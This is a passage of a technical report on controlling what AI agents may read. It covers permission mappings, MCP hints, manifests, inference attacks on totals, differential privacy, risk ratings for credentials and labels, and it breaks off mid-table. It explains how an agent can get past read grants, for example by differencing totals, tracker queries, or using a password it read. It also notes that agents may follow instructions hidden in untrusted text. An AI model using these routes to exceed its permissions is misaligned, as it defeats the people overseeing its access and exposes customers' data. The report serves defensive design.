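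Their sample function shows how easily a mapping can go wrong. It infers the action from the call's name. Calls with "reserve", "create" or "add" in their names need create permission, those with "update", "edit" or "modify" need write permission, and all others need read permission. `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission, while a harmless `get_address` would need create permission because "address" contains "add". The function is only an illustration, but a hurried developer might well write something similar.

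AC4A uses the opposite default for agents that work through a browser. A file links parts of a web page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts that the agent is not allowed to see. Parts that the file does not mention stay visible, since most of them are headings, logos and menus. This keeps the file short, but it means that reading is no longer denied by default. If the owner of a support website adds a panel with customers' telephone numbers, the agent can read them until somebody updates the file.

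Even with a correct mapping, a read can also reveal more than the mapping shows. An agent with access only to this week's calendar may see that a meeting repeats weekly and infer that it will take place next week. According to Sharma and Grossman, access control can't prevent such inferences.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event in June, and it could not read the credit card until the user allowed it. Sharma and Grossman chose the forbidden requests themselves and wrote the mappings for these demonstrations. The results therefore confirm that AC4A enforces a mapping it receives, but they do not measure how often mappings are wrong. Sharma and Grossman call writing and maintaining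 these mappings the most significant practical limitation of their system.

Putting permissions on resources helps when a record is available by several routes. An administrator can define access to contract 4471 once, and AC4A will apply the same permission to an API call and to a web page. But somebody has to map each route to the same resource tree. The developer of the customer-records service can reasonably do this for that service. A backup archive often has no such developer, and its file name will not show that it contains contract 4471.

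### From the approved policy to the controls

A restriction can get lost even when every component works correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service finds the credential valid, but it has no record of the approved text or recipient. The same can happen with reads. The head of support might approve counts of October's tickets by product, and a database administrator might implement this as a right to query the ticket table. The database would enforce that right correctly and still let the agent read every ticket from every year.

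Zhou and Zhang state what an implementation has to achieve. Let *P* be the approved policy, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) all the effects that these controls allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ stands for everything the policy permits. The requirement is

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Everything the controls would let the agent do must, once translated into the policy's terms, be something the policy permits. In the ticket example, the controls would allow a query for a complaint from 2019. In the policy's terms, that query is "read the text of one ticket from 2019", but the policy permits only counts for October. The implementation fails the condition even if the agent never runs such a query, so a clean log is not proof that the condition holds. Controls that block some permitted reads still satisfy the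 condition, although they may make the agent less useful.

A computer can check the condition under three assumptions. First, the policy and the tool descriptions must use a restricted formal language in which such questions always have a computable answer. Second, the translation must include every resource that a call might touch, even if it includes too many. Third, the agent must have no way to act outside the controls. The second assumption is the hardest to meet for a free-form database query or a shell command, because the translation may have to include the entire database.

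Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts* to supply the translation with reliable information. An effect contract would list the resources a tool operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. An enforcement point could compare the effect contract with the policy before each call. For the report agent's `open_contract` tool, the effect contract might state that the tool reads one file from the customer store and sends the opened contract's number to a search service.

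If a contract lists effects that the tool cannot have, the enforcement point will block useful work. If it omits effects that the tool does have, the enforcement point will allow unauthorised reads or disclosures. Contracts also go out of date. A tool may begin to forward its data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same, and an existing grant would then cover a disclosure that nobody approved. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining analysis of the tool's code, records of its past behaviour and descriptions from its developer, and comparing these whenever the tool changes. Where an operator cannot inspect an outside service, trial runs in an isolated environment could reveal some hidden effects. This is a research proposal, with no results from a working version.

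### Vocabularies in use

Most systems describe reads with much cruder labels. MCP provides two routes to data, resources and tools. Its revision of 28 July 2026 was still the latest in September, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). In that revision, Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) describes a resource as a piece of data with a unique identifier, and the application around the model decides how to bring it into the model's context. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as controlled by the model, with database queries and API calls among the examples. A company could offer contract 4471 either way. An enforcement point can compare the contract's identifier with a grant if the contract is a resource, but if it is the output of a general search tool, there is no identifier to compare until the search has run.

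Resources therefore suit a registry of reads better, and a server may tailor its list of resources to the caller's permissions. But the list is incomplete. One template, such as `file:///{path}`, can stand for any number of files, and a request to read a directory can return several files at once. In the previous revision of the protocol, tools may also return links to resources that do not appear in the list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). If a resource has an ordinary web address, the application may fetch it directly, and a check at the MCP server would miss the read.

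The specification requires servers to validate resource identifiers, but only recommends access controls for sensitive resources. As with the report agent's contract numbers, a valid identifier does not authorise the call. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, advises operators to check ownership on every call. Resources can carry optional notes on their intended audience, importance and last change, but none of these shows whether a resource is sensitive.

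Tools can carry four hints, one of which, `readOnlyHint`, indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post from March explains that, by default, a client should assume a tool without hints can change and destroy data. A client must also distrust the hints unless it trusts the server, since a server could label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The protocol's maintainers say that hints do not enforce anything.

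Even an accurate `readOnlyHint` can weaken control over what an agent reads. The maintainers give the example of a client that skips the confirmation dialog when a tool has this hint. A tool that opens payroll records is read-only, so the accurate label would remove a check that an administrator might want. The hint only indicates whether a call will change something, and a registry needs other information to determine whether the agent should see the result. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote a proposal for sensitivity annotations, which was still a draft in March. A Model Context Protocol interest group is now examining six proposals for changing the annotations, and whether the existing four are adequate.

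Some systems infer the type of an operation from its name. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence that registers each tool before an agent uses it. For the large catalogues of tools that MCP servers offer, it treats an operation as having outside consequences unless its name marks it as a read-only retrieval. This reverses the default in the AC4A sample, where an unfamiliar name counts as a read. The APEX default is better because an unclear name leads only to an unnecessary check. A misleading name still defeats it, such as a `get_report` operation that also marks the report as delivered. A bigger problem for controlling reads is that APEX records retrievals but does not check them against what the user's task allows. Its registry also marks no data as sensitive, so an operation that reads salaries falls into the same group as one that reads the weather.

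*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's app permissions to MCP servers and uses a more detailed set of permissions. It defines 18 in five groups, for files, the operating system, networks, devices such as cameras, and a few others such as location and the clipboard. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the permissions it needs, and runs in a container that blocks everything else. When a user runs a server, the system narrows the broad permissions, for example from reading files to reading one directory, or from using the network to contacting one address.

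There is no permission for database queries. A server that uses a local database file needs `filesystem.read`, and one that uses a remote database needs `network.client`. The user can limit `network.client` to the database's address, but the container can't distinguish between the tables behind that address. In one of the security tests, the container did not block a server with a flaw in how it handled database queries, because the server needed the database for its normal work.

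Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1 per cent of the servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6 per cent needed to read environment variables (settings that often include passwords), and 74.1 per cent needed to read files. Permissions this common do little to help an administrator tell servers apart.

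The paper's headline figure for the accuracy of these manifests, 80.9 per cent, is based on only 21 decisions, 17 of them acceptances. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four cases were still under discussion and 71 developers did not reply. One developer objected that permission to read environment variables should name the exact variables, and another that his server did not need `filesystem.read` because it used only APIs.

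In a second test, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4 per cent. Easy cases raise this figure, since few servers need a camera or Bluetooth and it is easy to agree on leaving them out. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests were right in every entry. Most of the errors were omissions, which are the safer kind under default deny. These figures measure only whether a manifest names the right broad permissions, not whether it identifies the right data.

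The difference appeared when the models labelled the same servers with Android's original permissions. Some manifests then included access to text messages, because the servers could control a phone attached to the computer. Bühler and colleagues counted these as false positives, since such servers work through a command-line program and should declare the permission to run commands. That permission describes the mechanism correctly, but an administrator would learn more from seeing access to text messages listed.

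Amazon Web Services sorts the operations of its services into access levels, which include list, read and write, with separate levels for changing permissions and for tagging. The list level lets a user see which objects exist without opening them, whereas AC4A would by convention treat both listing and opening as reading. The distinction is worth keeping for agents, since an agent may need to find a document before anyone decides whether it may open it. But a list can reveal a good deal by itself, for instance if it contains a file named `redundancies-march.xlsx`. Amazon's permission rules put the operation and the resources it applies to in separate fields, much as AC4A does, and the access level describes only the operation.

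### How fine should the entries be?

A registry with one entry for all database queries is easy to maintain, but it grants too much access unless something else restricts the data. Listing every column separately soon becomes unmanageable. A company with 200 tables of 15 columns each has 3,000 columns. With 40 agents, it would have to make 120,000 decisions about read access alone, and revise them whenever a table changed. Administrators would probably approve whole blocks of the list without looking, which would restore the broad access that the detail was supposed to prevent.

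Trees reduce the work, because one permission for a table covers all its columns. They also let access grow without anyone deciding that it should. Sharma and Grossman present it as an advantage that developers can add a new kind of data below an existing node without changing the old permissions. In their example, working hours are added under each day of a calendar, and anyone who could read the day can read them too. But if the support department adds a field for customers' health problems to the ticket table, every agent with permission for the table can read that as well. AC4A has no way to grant a parent and exclude one child, so to hide that field the administrator would have to replace the table permission with separate permissions for all the other columns.

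Removing a permission also has no effect while a broader one covers the same data. If an agent holds a grant for October and later receives one for the whole year, removing the October grant doesn't end its access to October's data. AC4A warns about redundancy when the broader grant comes first, but when the narrower one comes first, it keeps both and the user has to notice the overlap.

A workable compromise is to keep the registry's verbs few and put the detail into the scope of each grant. Listing, reading and writing may be enough if the scope names data and not just a system. The tree should branch where two people would make different decisions about access. For the ticket table, this might mean one node for product and date, which the monthly counts need, and another for names and complaint texts. Splitting product from date would add an entry without changing any decision. New columns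 should start in a separate node that no existing grant covers, until somebody has decided where they belong.

The company can also make calls easier to map by limiting what a tool accepts. If a tool accepts any database query, the mapping must cover the whole query language, whereas a tool that accepts only a month and a product has two arguments to check, and its developer can state exactly which rows it reads. The limit also prevents the agent from asking questions that nobody foresaw, which may matter little for a monthly report but a great deal for a fraud investigation.

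If an agent does need free-form queries, the database is the best place to check which data they reach. A gateway in front of the database has to predict from a query's text which tables it will reach, whereas the database must identify the actual tables and columns before it can run the query. If the report agent had its own account with rights to only the product and date columns, the database would apply that restriction to every query the agent sends it. The restriction would not cover the copy of the table in the nightly backup, which needs its own restriction in the file store.

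## Can an agent be allowed totals but not individual records?

A database can block an agent from a column entirely, but many tasks need a total from a sensitive column and none of its individual values. The head of support may want October's total refunds in the report, while the company may not want the agent to learn what any one customer received. Under the AEGIS rule for this case, a grant for aggregate figures does not extend to individual records. An administrator could write "totals only" in the constraints line of the report agent's grant, and the gateway could refuse any query that returns a single customer's row.

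Suppose 40 customers received refunds in October. The agent asks for the total and gets 24,800. It then asks for the total excluding customers in Norwich, where only one of the 40 lives, and gets 24,100. Both answers are totals, so both queries comply with the grant, but the difference shows that the Norwich customer received 700.

Many databases refuse totals over very small groups. A minimum of 30 customers would block a direct question about Norwich, but not these two queries, which cover 40 and 39 customers. An agent could run them without bad intent, since they are the obvious queries to run if the head of support asks how October would have looked without one unusual case.

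A stricter rule in Article V requires the system to refuse any query, export, summary or transmission that would expose sensitive information to an unauthorised party. Under that rule, the AEGIS Initiative would want the gateway to refuse the second query. But the gateway could detect the exposure only if it took into account the first total, which the agent already had. Its published checks compare a request with grants and policy rules, not with earlier answers.

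Dobkin, Jones and Lipton raised this objection to access control in general in *Secure Databases* (1979). They wrote that even mechanisms that track where data came from are the wrong tools for this problem, because they take no account of "a history of information already given out". Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, accordingly list inference controls, which stop people from deducing confidential facts from a series of statistical queries, as a separate safeguard from access controls. A "totals only" rule is an access control, so it needs an inference control as well.

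### Why limits on group size fail

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that the refund example is typical. It studied databases that answer a query only if it covers at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* of the *n* records. Without the upper limit, anyone could work out one person's value by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everybody.

Their sample database holds twelve members of a university college, with *k* = 2. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database rejects a direct query for her salary. But it returns the total salaries of all five women ($90,000) and of the four who are not computer science professors ($75,000), and the difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

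This method needs a new pair of queries for each person. A *general tracker* is a single condition *T* that works for the whole database, provided that it covers between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records. Let *q*(*X*) be the total over all records that satisfy *X*, and let *C* be a group too small to ask about. Then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − [*q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*)].

Each record outside *C* appears in exactly one of the first two totals, while each record in *C* appears in both. The bracket contains every record once, so subtracting it leaves *C*. With "male" as the tracker, the database answers all the queries needed to find Dodd's salary:

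| Query | Total salaries |
|---|---|
| Men, or female computer science professors | $119,000 |
| Women, or female computer science professors | $90,000 |
| Men | $104,000 |
| Women | $90,000 |

The result is again 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000.

Such trackers are hard to avoid. Denning and colleagues proved that a database has one whenever *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. For a minimum group of 30, that means 120 customers in 61 classes, which a table with towns, products and dates will easily exceed. Raising the minimum makes the database less useful, and they concluded that even severe limits may not secure it. They also thought trackers were easy to find by trial and error. In 1979, a person had to think up and type each trial, whereas an agent can run hundreds of queries during a task.

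One of their suggested remedies suits the report agent well. The company can divide the records into fixed blocks and give totals only for whole blocks, so that no combination of answers isolates anything smaller than a block. A tool that accepts only a month and a product does this, as long as each block contains enough customers. Adding a second tool that groups the same refunds by town could let the agent isolate smaller groups again, because the two tools' blocks would overlap.

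The records must also stay unchanged between queries. Denning and colleagues assumed that nobody updates the database while the queries run, but a live refund table changes all the time. If the agent asks for October's total before and after a single new refund, the difference between the two totals is the amount of that refund. The company could avoid this by calculating each month's totals once, after the month has closed, and letting the agent read only the stored results.

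### Approximate answers

Rounding the totals, or adding a small random error to each, protects individual records against subtraction when an agent makes two queries, but not when it makes many. Dinur and Nissim proved this in 2003, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a simple model. Each of *n* people has some attributes that the questioner knows and one secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the person received a refund. A query selects people by their known attributes and asks how many of them have a secret of 1. The database returns a count that may be wrong by up to α*n*.

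If a questioner can ask for the count in every possible group, and each answer is within α*n* of the true count, he can find the secrets of all but 4α*n* of the *n* people. With errors of up to 5 per cent of *n*, that is at least 80 per cent of them. He picks any list of guesses whose counts are also within α*n* of every answer. Suppose this list were wrong about more than 4α*n* people. Then more than 2α*n* of the errors would be in the same direction, say people marked 0 whose true value is 1. One query covered exactly those people, and its true and guessed counts would differ by more than 2α*n*. But both counts are within α*n* of the database's answer, so they can differ by at most 2α*n*. The list therefore cannot be wrong about more than 4α*n* people.

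Asking about every group takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> queries, or about a trillion for 40 people. A more practical attack uses an ordinary optimisation method and needs only a number of random queries proportional to *n*. It requires more accurate answers, but recovers most of the secrets if the errors are well below √*n*. In a table of 10,000 customers, √*n* is 100, so errors of ten or twenty in each count would give little protection against a long series of queries, even though they would look like a reasonable precaution.

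Queries in this model distinguish people only by their attributes, never by name, so a rule against queries about named customers would not help. Some of the paper's authors also reconstructed data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent such reconstruction, and they cite a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau on its own data in 2018.

The theorem does not cover every set of questions. Cohen and colleagues note that histograms, which count the records in each of several separate categories, allow strong protection with errors well below √*n*. The report agent's main task, counting tickets by product, produces a histogram. The agent becomes much harder to contain if it is also allowed to choose combinations of product, town, date and customer type.

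### Checking each query against the last ones

A database could use query auditing, which means keeping a history of its answers and refusing any query whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal an individual record. In the refund example, the database would answer the first query and refuse the second. However, working out what a long history reveals can take an impractical amount of computation, and a refusal can itself reveal private information.

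Suppose the agent asks for the largest refund among customers A, B and C, who all received different amounts, and gets 900. It then asks for the largest refund among A and B. If that is also 900, the auditor can answer, since the agent still won't know which of the two received it. If it is lower, answering would reveal that C received the 900, so the auditor refuses. But an agent that knows the auditor's rule will infer from the refusal that C received it.

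*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) prevents refusals from leaking information by making the auditor decide without looking at the true answer to the new query. The auditor may use only the earlier queries, their answers and the wording of the new query. The agent has the same information and could have predicted the refusal, so it learns nothing new from being refused. In the example, the auditor would have to refuse the second query even when the answer was harmless, because it cannot check whether the answer is harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a later method that also avoids leaks through refusals and handles a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

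Auditing also depends on a complete history. If one agent asks for the October total and another asks for the total without Norwich, each agent's separate history contains only one harmless query. The auditor would need a shared history for all agents that can exchange messages or read each other's reports. Whether an agent gets an answer then depends on the order of the queries. If the sales department's agent has already asked for the total without Norwich, the auditor may refuse to give the report agent the overall total, even though its grant allows it to read that total. The history also leaves out what an agent has learned elsewhere, such as a refund that a customer mentions in a complaint.

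### A grant that runs out

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It adds random noise to each answer and keeps account of how much all the answers together could reveal about any one person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), showed how to choose the noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of a database that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

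Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Any answer the agent sees would have been almost as likely if that person's data had been missing. The value of ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller value gives more protection. For ε = 0.5, they can differ by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, or about 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the Norwich customer was in the refund table could become at most about 62 per cent sure after seeing the answer.

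The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the true answer. For the refund total, this could be any amount, so the company first has to set a cap. If it counts no more than 1,000 per customer, adding or removing a customer changes the total by at most 1,000. The database then adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with

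scale = sensitivity / ε = 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000.

At this scale, moving the distribution by 1,000 in either direction changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>1,000/2,000</sup> = e<sup>0.5</sup>, as the definition requires. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2,830, which is about 11 per cent of the 24,800 total. If the agent repeats its two queries and subtracts one answer from the other, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4,000, far too large for the agent to detect a refund of 700.

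Without a further limit, the agent could average the noise away. If it ran each query 400 times with fresh noise, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would fall to 200, and the 700 would become visible. The database therefore needs a privacy budget, which limits the total privacy loss across queries. According to presentation slides from NIST, the US standards institute, if one release has privacy loss ε<sub>1</sub> and another has ε<sub>2</sub>, the two together have a loss of at most ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>. With a total budget of 2 and a loss of 0.5 per query, the database answers four queries and refuses the fifth.

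This makes the permission something the agent uses up. AIAM-1 suggests a similar optional constraint, a limit on the number of queries, but that does little when answers are exact, since two were enough to reveal the 700. Limits on use also normally reset after an hour or a day, whereas a privacy budget for the same data cannot safely reset, because the agent, its logs and everyone who received its report may still have the earlier answers. Deleting or revoking the grant stops further queries but does not reduce the privacy loss already incurred. If an administrator refilled the budget of 2 for October's refunds every month, the bound after a year would be 24, and e<sup>24</sup> is about 26 billion, so the guarantee would be meaningless.

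The budget must therefore be tied to the data, even though each grant belongs to one agent. Forty agents with a budget of 2 each could together cause a privacy loss of 80 on the same table. A registry that offered private totals would need to keep one budget per data set, shared by all agents, and decide how much of it each agent may use. November's refunds could have their own budget, but a customer with refunds in both months would be exposed to both losses.

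### What the noise costs

The company can spend its budget on a few fairly accurate answers or on many poor ones. For the October total, with a cap of 1,000 and a budget of 2, the choices look like this:

| Number of queries | ε per query | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 710 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2,830 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 14,140 | 57% |

Even the first row offers only modest protection. With a total loss of 2, someone who was 50 per cent sure that a given customer was in the table could become up to 88 per cent sure. A stricter budget of 0.5 would allow the company only one answer, with the 11 per cent error. The cap also distorts the total. If one customer received 5,000, the database would count only 1,000 of it, and a larger budget would not restore the other 4,000.

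The noise does not grow with the table, so it matters much less for large groups. If 4,000 customers had received refunds worth 2.48 million, the same noise of 2,830 would be about 0.1 per cent of the total. But if the original 40 refunds were split among ten products, each product's total would average 2,480, less than the standard deviation of its noise. The report would be worthless at the level of detail that makes individual customers easy to pick out. A better query interface cannot fully solve this problem, because an accurate total for a very small group reveals a lot about each member.

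Ticket counts need less noise than totals of money. If each customer counts for at most one ticket, the sensitivity is 1, and ε = 0.5 gives noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 tickets. A product with 120 tickets might be reported as 117 or 123, which is accurate enough for the head of support. Because each customer then falls under only one product, the database can release the counts for all products using the privacy budget of a single query. The agent can then reuse and analyse the noisy list as often as it likes without using any more of the budget.

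NIST reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on how to judge such claims. An administrator would likewise learn very little from a registry entry that only described a query tool as "differentially private". The entry should also give the value of ε, the total budget and what counts as one person's data. For example, a customer with five tickets has much weaker protection if the system hides the presence of one ticket than if it hides the presence of the customer.

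### Summaries and calendars

Much of what agents read is text, for which these calculations have no simple equivalent. Article V separates permission to read a summary from permission to read its source, but a summary can contain the source's sensitive details. Suppose a summary of October's complaints says that most concerned late deliveries and that a hospital has threatened to sue over a faulty monitor. If the company has only one hospital customer, the agent learns who complained, what about, and what they threatened to do, all without opening a ticket.

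Noise is hard to add to a summary of complaints because one complaint can change the whole summary. Limiting its length doesn't help much either, since the sentence about the hospital is short. The rule also restricts the report agent only if something else writes the summary. If the agent writes it, it must first read all the complaints, so the grant at most protects them from the summary's readers.

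One way round this is to have a separate program read each complaint, assign it one topic from a fixed list, and give the agent only noisy counts of the topics. Each complaint would add one to a single count, whatever its content. The agent could report that about 60 complaints concerned deliveries, but it could not report the complaint about the hospital, which may be the one the head of support most needs to know about. A person with access to the tickets would have to look for such cases.

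Permitted records can also reveal forbidden ones without any totals or summaries. In the AC4A calendar, the word "weekly" in this week's meeting revealed next week's meeting. Sharma and Grossman call it debatable whether this is a flaw in how the calendar application maps calls to permissions. The application could treat "weekly" as information about every later week and require permission for all of them. That would hide this week's meeting from the agent or, if the application can remove single fields, hide only the word.

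Removing the word may not be enough. If the agent can also read the past month, it will see the same meeting every Tuesday at ten and draw the same conclusion. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with this kind of leak in databases, where dependencies between values let a reader work out a sensitive value from non-sensitive ones. It notes that some existing defences protect only against exact reconstruction, and proposes a stricter standard called full deniability, under which answers must reveal nothing about the sensitive data. Meeting that standard for the calendar would mean withholding many of the past Tuesdays too, and an assistant that cannot see regular meetings is of little use for arranging new ones. A company would usually do better to accept that its agent can guess the routine meetings, and keep the confidential ones, past and future, in a separate calendar the agent cannot read.

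## How should the risk of a read be rated?

A customer's medical complaint needs more protection than a routine meeting, so a registry gives each capability a risk profile, a rating that sets how strictly the system treats each use. A low-rated read might go ahead at once and leave a single line in the log. If the rating is high, the system might wait for a human's approval, cap the number of records and log everything the agent received.

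Tannenbaum gives typical ratings for whole categories of capability in AEGIS:

| Category | Examples | Typical rating |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | read or write a file | low to medium |
| Network | fetch from or send to a web address | low to high |
| Data | query a database, call an API | medium to high |
| Compute | start a program | high |
| Configuration | change a system setting | high to critical |

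The sample registry entry `telemetry.query` is rated "low", although a search of login records is effectively a database query, which the table would rate medium or above. The AEGIS Initiative itself warns in its draft on agent identity that this query may leak sensitive operational intelligence if the agent can also send mail outside the company.

The rating also has little effect unless a policy rule explicitly refers to it, because nothing in RFC-0003's decision procedure uses an entry's risk level apart from the undefined "risk overrides" step. A sample rule from the AEGIS Initiative requires confirmation for a software deployment with a risk score of 8 or more, but the document does not explain how that score relates to a level such as "high". Changing an entry from low to critical may therefore leave every decision the same.

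A risk rating for `filesystem.read` is more useful as a default than as a fixed value. The administrator can adjust it when writing a grant, because the grant's scope shows which files are involved. If a fixed rating reflects the most sensitive file the agent could open, it has to be critical, and someone must approve every read, even of a canteen menu. People who approve hundreds of harmless reads soon stop checking them. If the rating reflects the typical file instead, it will be low, and a payroll file will get as little scrutiny as the menu.

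Some vendors nevertheless rate a tool only by whether it reads or writes. In *find_capability*, a page about one MCP search tool, PolicyLayer rates the tool as low risk because it only retrieves data, and adds that "Read-only tools are generally safe to allow by default." AWS also puts read-only systems in the lowest of its four scopes for agentic AI, but only if a human starts them and they follow a fixed path. The report agent chooses its own reads, so it would not qualify.

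### Four files, one permission

An agent with `filesystem.read` could open any of these:

| File | Sensitivity | Volume | Possible recipients | Can the company undo a disclosure? | Reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product manual | none | one document | anyone | no need | low |
| One customer's file | personal data | one person | readers of the report, the model's provider | no | medium |
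| 100,000 customer files | personal data | 100,000 people | the same | no | critical |
| Stored password | gives access to other systems | one line | anyone who sees the agent's output | partly, by changing the password | that of the most dangerous thing it permits |

It makes more sense to start with sensitivity than to average the columns. Volume and recipients should then raise the rating only if the content could do harm. An average would rate the password file too low because the file is tiny, and the manual too high because it has unlimited recipients.

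Like a row limit, the risk rating has to reflect the total across calls. For the ticket report, the company might keep the rating at medium for the first 40 customers whose files the agent opens in a month, require approval for customers 41 to 200, and refuse any beyond that.

The recipients of what an agent reads usually include the model's provider, which is often overlooked. If the agent runs on a rented model, the text of every file it opens goes to the provider, even if the agent has no tool for sending anything. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) advises organisations to obtain legally binding agreements that the provider will neither log this text nor train models on it.

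Reversibility is a standard factor in rating agents' actions. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, names it along with the scope of an agent's actions and its autonomy, and Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* also lists access to sensitive data among the factors in the regulator's framework. For reads, the form should ask whether the company could undo a disclosure of the data. Otherwise, an assessor might give a read the best possible score for reversibility because it leaves the file unchanged. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposed MCP hint, `reversibleHint`, which would indicate that a tool's effects can be undone. A developer could honestly set it to "true" for a tool that opens medical records, even though the company could not undo a disclosure of those records.

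### Passwords and other credentials

A password, access key or similar credential works much like a capability token, because whoever holds it can use the rights attached to it. An agent that reads one can therefore do more than its own grants allow.

In the access matrix for the ticket report, the agent may read the customer file store, while the billing program may also write to it. If the file store contains an old settings file with the billing program's password, an agent that opens this file can log in as the billing program and change invoices. The agent's registry entry still lists only `filesystem.read`, but the read has in effect given it `filesystem.write`, and its changes will be recorded in the file store's log under the billing program's name.

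A credential's rating should therefore be at least as high as that of anything it permits. If *A*(*c*) is the set of operations that a credential *c* makes possible, then

risk(read *c*) ≥ max { risk(*o*) : *o* ∈ *A*(*c*) }.

The set has to include indirect gains. If the password opens a vault of other passwords, *A*(*c*) also contains everything those permit.

If an agent can reach other systems only through an enforcement point, it may be unable to use the password. This reduces the risk, but the agent could still copy the password into its report, where a reader could use it. Keeping credentials out of the scope of every read grant is safer. The tool proxy can hold them and add them to approved requests, so the agent never needs to see them.

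MCP's current hints do not help to find such reads. In *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Vaughan (2026) points out that a tool can be accurately labelled as read-only and confined to its local environment, and still read credentials from local files. He describes a proposal to add a `reads_private_data` field, but this would still not distinguish a customer's address from an administrator's password.

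### Disclosure and influence

So far the danger has been that data gets out. The influence of untrusted text on the agent that reads it is a separate risk, and the two vary independently:

| What the agent reads | Risk of disclosure | Risk of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | low | low |
| Payroll file | high | low |
| Public web page | low | high |
| Customer's complaint | medium | high |

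Combining disclosure and influence in one rating leads to the wrong controls. A high rating for the public web page might make the agent wait for approval to open it, but an approver who has not read the page cannot judge whether its text will mislead the agent. A low rating would give the page the same controls as the canteen menu. Controls on disclosure mostly have to apply before the read, by narrowing the scope or requiring approval, but controls on influence can also apply afterwards. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that software could mark a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and require stricter approval for its later actions.

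MCP's `openWorldHint` is relevant to influence because it indicates whether a tool deals with outside entities. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside a single machine, depending on where the server runs. Neither meaning works for the ticket database, which is inside the company but holds complaints that customers wrote. A rating for influence should depend on who could have written the data, wherever the company stores it.

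Read-only access is a useful limit, but the term "read-only" describes neither risk. GitHub offers a read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of users turn on, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. An agent in such a mode could still read private code and follow instructions hidden in a comment.

Some reads do harm directly. Khoo and colleagues list the risk that an agent will overload a database with inefficient or repeated queries, which could stop everyone else's work without changing any data. A read from an outside service also sends the query to that service. If the report agent searches the web for "hospital faulty monitor lawsuit" with a customer's name, the search company learns about the complaint before the agent receives any results.

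### Classification labels

To rate a read by its content, the system needs to know what the content is. The usual method is to give it a classification label, such as "public", "internal" or "confidential", that determines which rules apply. The AEGIS Initiative calls classification a prerequisite for governing information. Under Article V, an agent needs a grant for the "sensitive" level to open a document with that label, and the system must log the access in more detail than for a public document.

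The person who creates a document often chooses its label, but software can also assign one. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* reports that Microsoft's office products allow both methods. Labels can also be inherited. A file may take its folder's label, a column may take its table's, and an agent's output may have to take the labels of everything the agent read. Inheritance saves work but can set the label too low. For example, if a manager saves a list of planned redundancies in a folder marked "internal", the list becomes "internal" too. An inherited label should therefore be a minimum that the document's own label can raise.

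Article V has no rule for unlabelled documents. Refusing access to them would be consistent with default deny, but the agent could then do very little in a company with twenty years of unlabelled files. Treating them as public would expose any sensitive files that nobody had labelled. A company could instead assign provisional labels by location, such as "confidential" for everything in the legal department's folders, and open up individual folders after someone has looked through them.

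Labels that are too low or too high can both expose sensitive documents. The registry will let agents read a contract that somebody marked "public" by mistake. If staff mark every document "confidential", the report agent will need access to confidential documents to do anything, and an administrator will grant it, including access to the documents that really are sensitive.

Automatic labelling can cover old files quickly, but a single accuracy figure reveals little about how well it works. Suppose a company has a million files, of which 10,000 are confidential. A program recognises 95 per cent of the confidential files and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others:

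| | Flagged as confidential | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
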